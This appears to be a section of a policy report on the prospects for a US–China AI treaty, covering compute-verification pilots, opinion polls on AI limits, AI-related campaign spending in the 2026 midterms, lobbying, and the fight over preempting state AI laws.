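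Amodo's pilot runs on one rack of Nvidia servers. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks in a research cluster so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the checks and publish the results, including failures. The experiments are sensible, but both companies have a business interest in verification, and tests on a few racks don't show that the checks would work in a data center with 100,000 chips owned by a government trying to cheat. The tools also need to reveal enough to catch a violation without exposing model weights or military secrets.

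IFP wants the two governments to prepare verification measures together, and it recommends a larger program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, would lead a consortium with industry to build test equipment and a fully verifiable data center. The Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation would fund research. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its permission. CAISI would receive at least $84 million a year, far less than one large data center costs.

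IFP also wants to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Its proposal for tracking sales of American chips would help enforce those controls and verify a later agreement. Tighter controls could make China less willing to cooperate, but most of the research would remain useful if China refused, so it may appeal to senators who distrust Beijing. Nuclear arms control offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The Senate did not consent until 1990, when it voted 98 to 0 after scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site and negotiators had agreed on better checks.

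### Who would change position

Effective verification would put the most pressure on the frontier developers. Once inspectors could check Chinese laboratories and Beijing had agreed to let them in, the companies that have called for a slowdown would have to support an agreement or explain what else they wanted, and so would Karp.

Some Republicans might also come to support an agreement. The America First Policy Institute has already published an argument for using technical verification instead of trusting China, and Steinhauser wants a verifiable deal. Undecided senators would probably wait for retired generals or former intelligence officials to vouch for the inspections. The AFL-CIO could more easily support a slowdown if China were demonstrably slowing down too, though its construction unions would still worry about losing building work.

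If there were proof that China was obeying an equal limit, ITIF would lose its argument about China but keep the one about delayed medicines. Andreessen Horowitz would hardly change its position, because it opposes restricting model development in any country. Trump and Johnson want the United States to stay ahead, so equal limits would not satisfy them unless they stopped believing the lead was worth having or began to fear its consequences. Makers of autonomous weapons would also have little reason to change their position, since counting chips in data centers reveals almost nothing about the software in a drone.

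Better verification would make an agreement worse for some opponents. China would not open its data centers unless the United States opened its own, and more thorough inspections would cause more alarm both at the Pentagon and among Glenn Beck's audience. Tools that confirm a few narrow facts remotely, without giving anyone access to the models, might satisfy the Pentagon. They would probably do less to reassure Beck's listeners, who object to foreign authority over Americans no matter how little the inspectors can see.

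## What polls show about public support

Americans in general seem much more open to international rules on AI than Glenn Beck's listeners are. In the few polls that mention such rules, supporters outnumber opponents by a wide margin. But pollsters have seldom asked about an agreement that would legally bind the United States. They have asked far more often whether people fear AI or want it to slow down, and the answers to those questions don't show whether people would support a treaty.

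### Polls that mention other countries

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closest to asking about a real treaty. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 74 percent of adults wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce the ban. Respondents first read a briefing and arguments for and against the treaty, which experts on both sides had reviewed. Each argument against the treaty was found convincing by 60 to 64 percent of respondents, and each argument for it by 74 to 81 percent, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

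Sixty percent of respondents found an argument against a treaty convincing and 74 percent found one for it convincing, so at least 34 percent found both convincing. Opponents could hope to win some of them over. Support had also slipped from 81 percent in March 2024.

Republicans (75 percent) were almost as favorable as Democrats (77 percent), despite the UN agency. In the most Republican states, support was 71 percent. Support in those states matters most in the Senate, because 17 states could supply the 34 senators needed to defeat a treaty.

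Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, asked about safety standards for the most advanced models. The question in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) compares such standards to international agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. It then gives the supporters' argument that AI risks cross borders, and the opponents' argument that an agreement could give foreign governments influence over American companies while China carries on without restrictions. After reading this, 55 percent of respondents supported the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI" and 26 percent opposed it.

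Democrats supported the idea by 55 to 28 percent, Republicans by 49 to 33 and independents by 60 to 16. With only about 340 Republicans and 350 Democrats in the sample, the six-point gap in support between the parties could easily be due to chance. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, labels this result as support for coordinating with allies, but the question's wording is broader. Allies appear only in the supporters' argument, so a respondent could have imagined an agreement with or without China. It is also unclear from the question whether the standards would be binding, so the result is a better guide to opinion on a standards body than on a slowdown.

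In the same survey, 65 percent supported a formal domestic safety review for advanced models and 19 percent opposed it. Support for international standards was ten points lower. Some of that difference may come from the opponents' arguments, since the one against the domestic review does not mention China or foreign governments. Senators would hear arguments about both in any ratification debate.

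In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whom the United States should work with in developing AI. It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the country's position against rivals. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 42 percent preferred a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent a smaller group of close allies, and 14 percent working alone. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats chose the broad coalition, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. This is good evidence that few Americans want the country to develop AI alone. But countries can develop AI together without accepting any limits on it, so the result is about as consistent with support for the administration's Pax Silica group as with support for a treaty.

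Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND asked people who they would "trust most to manage and operate" more capable AI systems (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The choices included the US government, private firms, a foreign government, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, the two partnerships were the most popular.

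The RAND researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that respondents distrusted every institution listed, which would be a worse sign for an international inspectorate. The question was also about who should run advanced AI, a much larger role than checking that governments keep an agreement.

In the study, a person's odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" rose by about 14 percent for each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership in AI, on a ten-point scale. The odds of choosing a multinational partnership hardly changed. Concern about Chinese leadership seems to draw people toward American control without turning them against international bodies.

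In the newest of these polls, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68 percent supported the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Some of these supporters may like only the bill's main provision, so the figure is weak evidence of support for its clause on international agreements.

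| Poll | When | Who answered | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | July 30 to August 7, 2025 | 1,202 adults | Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% in favor |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10 and 11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% for, 26% against |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025 | Adults nationwide | Partners for developing AI | 42% broad coalition, 14% alone |
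| RAND (Sargent and colleagues) | March and April 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whom to trust to run advanced AI | "None of the above" first, then partnerships |
| Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Sanders-Casar bill | 68% in favor |

None of these results measures support specifically for a treaty with China or for a treaty banning superintelligence, the two proposals that frontier developers and safety groups care about most. Other polls provide indirect evidence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an October survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette opposed companies building superintelligent AI. In 2024 polling by America's New Majority Project, a group linked to former House speaker Newt Gingrich, only 4 percent of Americans trusted the Chinese Communist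 Party a great deal to comply.

People who distrust Beijing might still support a treaty with inspections, since distrust is a reason to want inspectors. To find out, pollsters would have to describe the inspections and test whether that changes respondents' answers.

### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute also made respondents choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI, drawn from three options. Under "no regulation", only the users of a model would be held responsible for illegal acts. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers of the most advanced models would have to meet safety and security standards. Under a "ban", nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

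Respondents preferred standards over no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and over the ban by 66 to 21. They preferred the ban over no regulation by 63 to 17.

A campaigner for the Sanders-Casar bill who quoted only the last result could say that voters want a ban by more than three to one. An industry lobbyist could quote only the choice between standards and the ban and say, also accurately, that barely a fifth of voters want a ban, but this would hide how few of the others want to leave AI unregulated. Many of the 78 percent who preferred standards to no regulation may have wanted a ban and chosen the strictest option available, so they are not necessarily all moderates.

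The three results show that most voters put standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. At least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21) chose the ban only when standards were not an option. The order was the same in both parties, although Democrats preferred the ban to no regulation by a wider margin, 73 to 11 compared with 56 to 24 among Republicans. The institute thinks people who chose the ban were mostly refusing to leave AI ungoverned, and this seems right.

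Support for a local ban on data centers also depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety standards.

Support for something like a halt therefore depends heavily on the question:

| What people considered | Form of the question | Share in favor |
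|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| The Sanders-Casar bill | Support for a bill | 68% |
| A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | Choice against no regulation | 63% |
| Stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | One of four options on pace | 30% |
| A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe | Choice against safety standards | 21% |

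The 82, 63 and 21 percent all come from the AI Policy Institute's June survey, so the same people gave all three answers within minutes. A law based on the statement that 82 percent agreed with would come close to the ban that 21 percent chose, although the statement sounds moderate. People also tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, especially when they hear no opposing argument.

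The 30 percent comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same preference in September, with most Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Middle positions usually get the most support when pollsters offer them.

The "no regulation" option was also a weak alternative to compare with standards, because few organized groups argue for it. Andreessen Horowitz accepts federal testing of dangerous abilities, and the White House Accord relies on voluntary promises. The institute did test some alternatives closer to those positions, and they drew about three times the 8 percent support for no regulation, though still far less than government requirements. Standards written by the companies themselves got 24 percent, against 62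 percent for government standards, and voluntary review of new models got 22 percent, against 65 percent for required review.

The Senate's final vote on a treaty is a choice between joining and staying out, so it is closer to a comparison with no regulation than to a comparison with safety standards. This helps supporters of a strict treaty, but opponents could change the comparison by offering a milder bill, such as the voluntary guidelines in the Stop Rogue AI Act. A senator could then vote against a halt and still tell voters they had supported a safety law. Supporters of a halt would do best if theirs were the only proposal on the floor, which is unlikely.

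### Fear of AI and the wish to lead

Americans are worried about AI in general, and the polls agree on this much more closely than on remedies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but 54 percent of Republicans also said it was moving too fast.

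The public may not share safety groups' greatest fear, a loss of control over AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent of respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. An agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, which Amodei suggested to the Security Council as a starting point, might therefore be easier to explain to voters than a limit on training meant to prevent a loss of control.

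Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, but a majority do not feel strongly about it. Gallup found that 79 percent called it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The 79 and 43 percent figures differ mostly because the polls used different scales. In the Pew poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important (54 percent to 34 percent), and people over 65 were much more likely to do so than people under 30.

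The public considers keeping AI under human control more important than competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said the government should treat human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

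Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans think China is ahead in developing AI, 12 percent think the United States is, and a third are not sure. The belief that China leads could complicate a campaign for a joint slowdown. Negotiators would expect an equal limit to reduce the United States' lead, but many voters would think it was holding China back. Others might fear that it would lock the United States into second place. These polls don't show which reaction would be more common.

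When pollsters ask people to choose between AI safety and racing ahead, a majority usually chooses safety, though the margins vary widely. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, while two in ten wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll shared with TIME, 75 percent of both parties preferred caution to racing. Neither poll required respondents who chose caution to accept losing the race.

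*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But in a Politico poll five months later, respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep a lead. The wording may explain much of the difference between the polls, since people can support "stricter rules" and still hope that companies will innovate, but they can't hope for that if they agree to "slow down".

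Nearly all these questions describe the United States limiting itself while China continues. A binding agreement would limit both countries, so the polls may well understate support for a joint slowdown. Opponents would argue that China would cheat and continue anyway, and this argument can sway some people. When a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project raised the prospect of China leading in AI, the share of voters wanting AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but half still preferred limits.

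A 2018 experiment suggests that a single message has little effect on most people. In the experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers showed Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most barely changed what people thought about military investment or cooperation. The exception was a warning about the dangers of an arms race, which cut agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but people knew much less about AI then, and a real campaign would repeat its messages for months.

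### How firm the support is

Several of the most favorable poll results come from groups with an interest in them. The AI Policy Institute says in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) that its purpose is to educate people about the "urgent need" for oversight because of the risks from superintelligence, and it has a sister organization that lobbies Congress. Data for Progress generally favors the kind of legislation Sanders writes.

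An advocacy group's involvement in a poll is more a reason to read the questions closely than to dismiss the results. The AI Policy Institute publishes its full wording, and its own survey produced the best evidence that a ban is unpopular. Gallup, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC, which do not campaign on AI, find broadly similar support for safety rules. They have not asked about binding international limits, so nobody can check the advocates' figures on those limits against a more neutral pollster's.

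The way pollsters find respondents can also distort results. The Maryland program and the AI Policy Institute both used opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online, usually for small rewards. Some click through without reading or make up their answers. Pew once asked members of such a panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. False answers tend to be "yes", so they inflate support for almost any proposal. The AI Policy Institute reduces the problem by giving less weight to people who fail attention checks. Questions that ask respondents to choose between two policies are also less vulnerable than yes-or-no questions.

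AP-NORC, Pew, Gallup and RAND recruit their panels at random, which makes their samples more trustworthy than those from opt-in panels. Of these four, only Gallup and RAND asked about international arrangements in the polls cited here, and neither asked about an agreement that would restrict anyone. The Maryland poll, which used opt-in panels, is the only one that included a question clearly about a ban by treaty.

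Few voters have thought about any of these proposals before a pollster mentions them. In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. An AI treaty is a real idea, but much of the support for one must be similarly improvised. The Maryland program's briefings reduce this problem because respondents had to think about the subject before answering. But the briefings also left them better informed than the public would be during a ratification fight.

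The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has tested whether this support would survive a well-funded opposition campaign. In September 2012, 61 percent of California voters told pollsters they supported Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, and 25 percent opposed it. Food and seed companies then led a campaign that spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters spent, and warned of higher grocery bills. In November, the measure lost with 48.6 percent of the vote. An AI treaty would not be on the ballot, so advertising would affect it less directly, but in both cases a majority supported a general idea before opponents had spent heavily to publicize its drawbacks.

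Party loyalty could affect support as much as advertising. Republican support in the AI Policy Institute's question on international standards was 49 percent, and the question named no politician. Some of those Republicans would probably turn against a specific agreement if Trump denounced it, but support could rise if he negotiated one himself, as Steinhauser hopes. Opinion still seems fairly open to change because neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, while 39 percent trusted neither. Sixty-seven percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

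Even firm public support has little effect if it doesn't change how people vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between May 29 and June 3. Of those surveyed, 27 percent said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent did both. A senator who voted against a treaty would have little to fear from the rest of the 27 percent, unless they disliked the senator for other reasons.

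The Argument ran its survey before the Hugging Face breach and the September essays, so the public may now give the issue more weight. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue. If it does, the reasons may be more immediate than extinction. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) reports that a July survey by the center-left think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO found that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. A treaty that promised to protect jobs might therefore win more active support than one that promised only to prevent a catastrophe, although a limit on training would do much less to protect jobs than to prevent a catastrophe.

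### A survey that would test it

A better survey would describe specific agreements and then present people with campaign messages like those they would hear. Pollsters would take a random sample of registered voters and randomly assign each person to one of four agreements: a halt, a slowdown that includes China, a standards body of friendly governments, or limits on autonomous weapons. A short description would give the terms, including who must stop doing what, whether China has joined, and whether foreign inspectors may enter American data centers.

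Each respondent would first choose between joining the agreement and staying out, then between joining and passing a milder domestic law. The AI Policy Institute's results show how much the second choice could change measured support for joining.

Half the people in each group would then see advertisements from both sides, with opponents' ads outnumbering supporters' by perhaps three to one, and would hear that Trump opposes the agreement. The other half would see none of this. The pollsters would not learn whether the ads or Trump's opposition had more effect, but a senator mostly needs to know their combined effect. A second interview a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

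The pollsters should also ask about sovereignty before describing any agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulation in several countries, includes a suitable question about whether a country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Comparing those answers with people's later choices would show how much of the opposition comes from distrust of foreign authority. Finally, the pollsters should ask whether people would vote against a senator who shared their views on the economy but disagreed with them about the agreement.

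A poll would need about 800 people in each of the eight groups, or 6,400 in all, to detect a seven-point shift reliably. That is less than twice the size of Pew's June sample. A larger sample in Republican states would be worth paying for, because most of the senators who could block a treaty represent those states.

Suppose 60 percent supported a slowdown with China before the advertisements. If 55 percent still supported it afterward, including about half of Republicans, senators would have good reason to think the support was real. If support fell to 40 percent, the favorable polls of the past two years would mostly have recorded people's first reaction to an idea nobody had yet attacked.

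## Campaign money, lobbying and votes

A senator who trusted those polls would still have to consider who pays for campaigns. Investors and executives who want light regulation put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm elections, but so did people who want stricter rules. The elections were therefore a poor test of whether money outweighs public opinion. The fight over state AI laws is a better test. Most of the industry wants Congress to override those laws, but Congress has not done so.

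### The main spenders

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

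*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the network's total funding higher, at $125 million. That figure is hard to reconcile with the network's accounts. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by then and finished the cycle with just over $20 million, a total close to the $75 million from the named donors. The higher figure may include pledges or money for affiliated groups.

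Its main opponent is the Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation speaks for the network. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, which sent about $24 million to three super PACs.

| Network | Known sources of money | Spending on candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (Think Big for Democrats, American Mission for Republicans) | Andreessen, Horowitz, their firm a16z, the Brockmans | $36.0 million |
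| Public First (Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans) | Public First Action; Anthropic's chief executive and researchers | $26.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and other groups favoring regulation | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Roughly $18 million |

The first two totals come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses FEC filings through November 11. The third is the remainder of the $44.4 million that Gage counts for all groups favoring regulation. On these figures, those groups outspent Leading the Future by about $8 million.

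Guardrails Alliance is the closest thing to a union-backed AI committee. It draws on AI company employees and two teachers' unions, the AFT and the AAUP. Its super PAC and nonprofit had together raised $11.7 million by October, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026). Curi also reports an analysis that put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million.

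Meta has concentrated on state elections. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on them through several committees. One payment of $1.37 million went to Forge the Future, a Texas committee, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*. State legislators do not vote on treaties, so this money relates to an international agreement only indirectly, through the state laws that a federal bill might override.

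Some groups reveal much less, including Innovation Council Action, which White House adviser David Sacks backs. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that this kind of nonprofit does not have to name its donors, although it must report any campaign ads it buys. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the group planned to use a scorecard of lawmakers' loyalty to Trump's AI agenda to decide whom to support.

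### Company money and personal money

The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups by September. The figure combines donations from companies and individuals, and OpenAI objects to counting the two together.

OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded political committee. It describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and says it neither directs the group nor has insight into its operations. The statement does not mention gifts to political nonprofits, which is how Anthropic gave its money.

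This distinction matters when predicting OpenAI's position on a treaty. The company's published policy asks for mandatory safety rules, while Brockman, its president, has funded a group that opposes strict ones. But senators who know that he signed the White House Accord for OpenAI may find it hard to treat his $25 million as purely personal spending. OpenAI's staff seem to have had the same difficulty, since Curi reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million partly because of a revolt inside the company.

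Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs, and the company gave to the nonprofit Public First Action. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not go toward elections. That condition may have had little practical effect, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for issue campaigns can move other donors' money into elections. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this secrecy in a movement that demands openness from AI companies.

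### The races where they spent most

| Race | Who spent, and for whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First, $15.0 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, $8.2 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
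| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Montana's 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, at least $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |

The New York primary in June was by far the most expensive of these contests. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future could claim a victory when he lost, and the industry's money may have helped to keep him out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

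In November, Democrats won both the House and the Senate (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). This makes the AI groups' results hard to interpret. Tomorrow Together opposed six Republicans, all of whom lost, but many other Republicans lost too.

Public First backed candidates from both parties for the same reason, so its record helps separate the effect of party from the effect of money. Gage lists four Democrats it supported, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If AI policy or advertising had decided these races, the gap between the parties should have been smaller.

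Representative Jimmy Gomez's loss does not fit the wave. Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez, a Democrat from a heavily Democratic district in Los Angeles. But he had nearly lost the seat in 2022, before any of these groups existed, so this race alone is not strong evidence of the group's influence.

Many of the AI groups' advertisements did not mention AI. Among the more than 300 online video campaigns Koltai analyzed, one praised Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA" and another called Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. In Texas, Public First's committees also used opposite messages about Trump to appeal to each party's voters. Candidates who win with this kind of help have no mandate on AI, but they may well remember which group supported them.

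Candidates' own campaigns talked about technology much more. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted Democratic advertising on technology or AI in 136 federal and governors' races, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules on technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message wins needs better evidence than the number of candidates who tried it. But the count shows that campaigns expected to gain from attacking the industry. Some ads attacked Buckhout for accepting help from an AI super PAC, and Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline".

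In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people said this about other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Data centers probably account for much of the 56 percent. On the same day, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters who are angry about electricity bills may have no view on whether China should allow inspectors into its AI laboratories.

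### Why a win rate says so little

Political groups often publicize how many of their candidates won. A group that supports 20 candidates, each with a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, should expect 19 victories and could publicize a 95 percent success rate even if its advertisements persuade nobody.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, shows how misleading a win rate can be. It claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes.

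AI groups also favored safe races. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Texas Republican, Jessica Steinmann, in primaries that were never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, which inflates its success rate whether one counts candidates or dollars. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* found that 69 percent of the group's general election money in decided races had backed winners, compared with 44 percent for all outside groups.

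A win rate can also understate influence, because a group may support a candidate who is sure to win in order to gain access. There is good experimental evidence that money buys access. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the request described them as donors.

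Campaign money can also influence legislators through fear. Election results do not show when a legislator drops a bill to avoid $8 million in hostile advertising. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor who began giving to candidates open to AI regulation, told Axios that he wanted to keep this fear from silencing legislators. The threat has weakened since November, when Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future has money left and says it will return in 2028.

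### What lobbying reports reveal

Companies lobby Congress every year, whether or not there is an election. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Nvidia nearly $5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. The three smaller totals had grown fast since 2024, when OpenAI spent $1.8 million, Anthropic $720,000 and Nvidia $640,000. The US Chamber of Commerce spent about $76 million in 2024.

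The two sides spent $23 million on Bores's primary, nearly four times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying in 2025. Lobbying may still matter more for a treaty, because it continues after the election, when staff are writing the text that senators will vote on.

Organizations that lobby must file quarterly reports listing their total lobbying spending, the subjects they lobbied on and the parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. Meta's $26 million therefore covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and taxes, and nobody outside the company can say how much of it concerned AI.

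No major AI company or trade group is publicly known to have named a binding international AI agreement in a lobbying report. There has been little to name, because no such agreement is before the Senate. A filing could also cover the subject with a broad phrase like "artificial intelligence policy". If a president submitted a treaty, the reports would start to show who was lobbying on it, but not who was for or against it. Readers would have to learn that from letters and testimony.

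### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Few members had paid attention to the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterward that she had not known about it and would have voted no if she had.

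In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it could stay in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to accept it. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions, child safety groups, musicians who feared digital imitations of their voices, AI safety groups and Steve Bannon. Amodei also opposed it publicly.

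Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed Cruz's provision, because even he voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. The outcome depended on a handful of Republicans whose votes would have made a majority, and it might have been different if Blackburn had not changed her mind. The companies lost even though they had far more money than the child safety groups and the musicians.

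In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that businesses do best on technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians then depend on them for expertise, and that this advantage shrinks when an issue becomes prominent. This could explain why the moratorium passed the House quietly but died in the Senate after governors and broadcasters had publicized it. Developers did better in the quieter negotiations over New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that weakened it, including much lower fines, before signing it in December 2025.

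The Brennan Center (2025) noted that supporters of preemption had already signaled a new attempt. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language in November 2025. They hoped to put it in the annual defense bill but failed.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, however, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws. Since the order, the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President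 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

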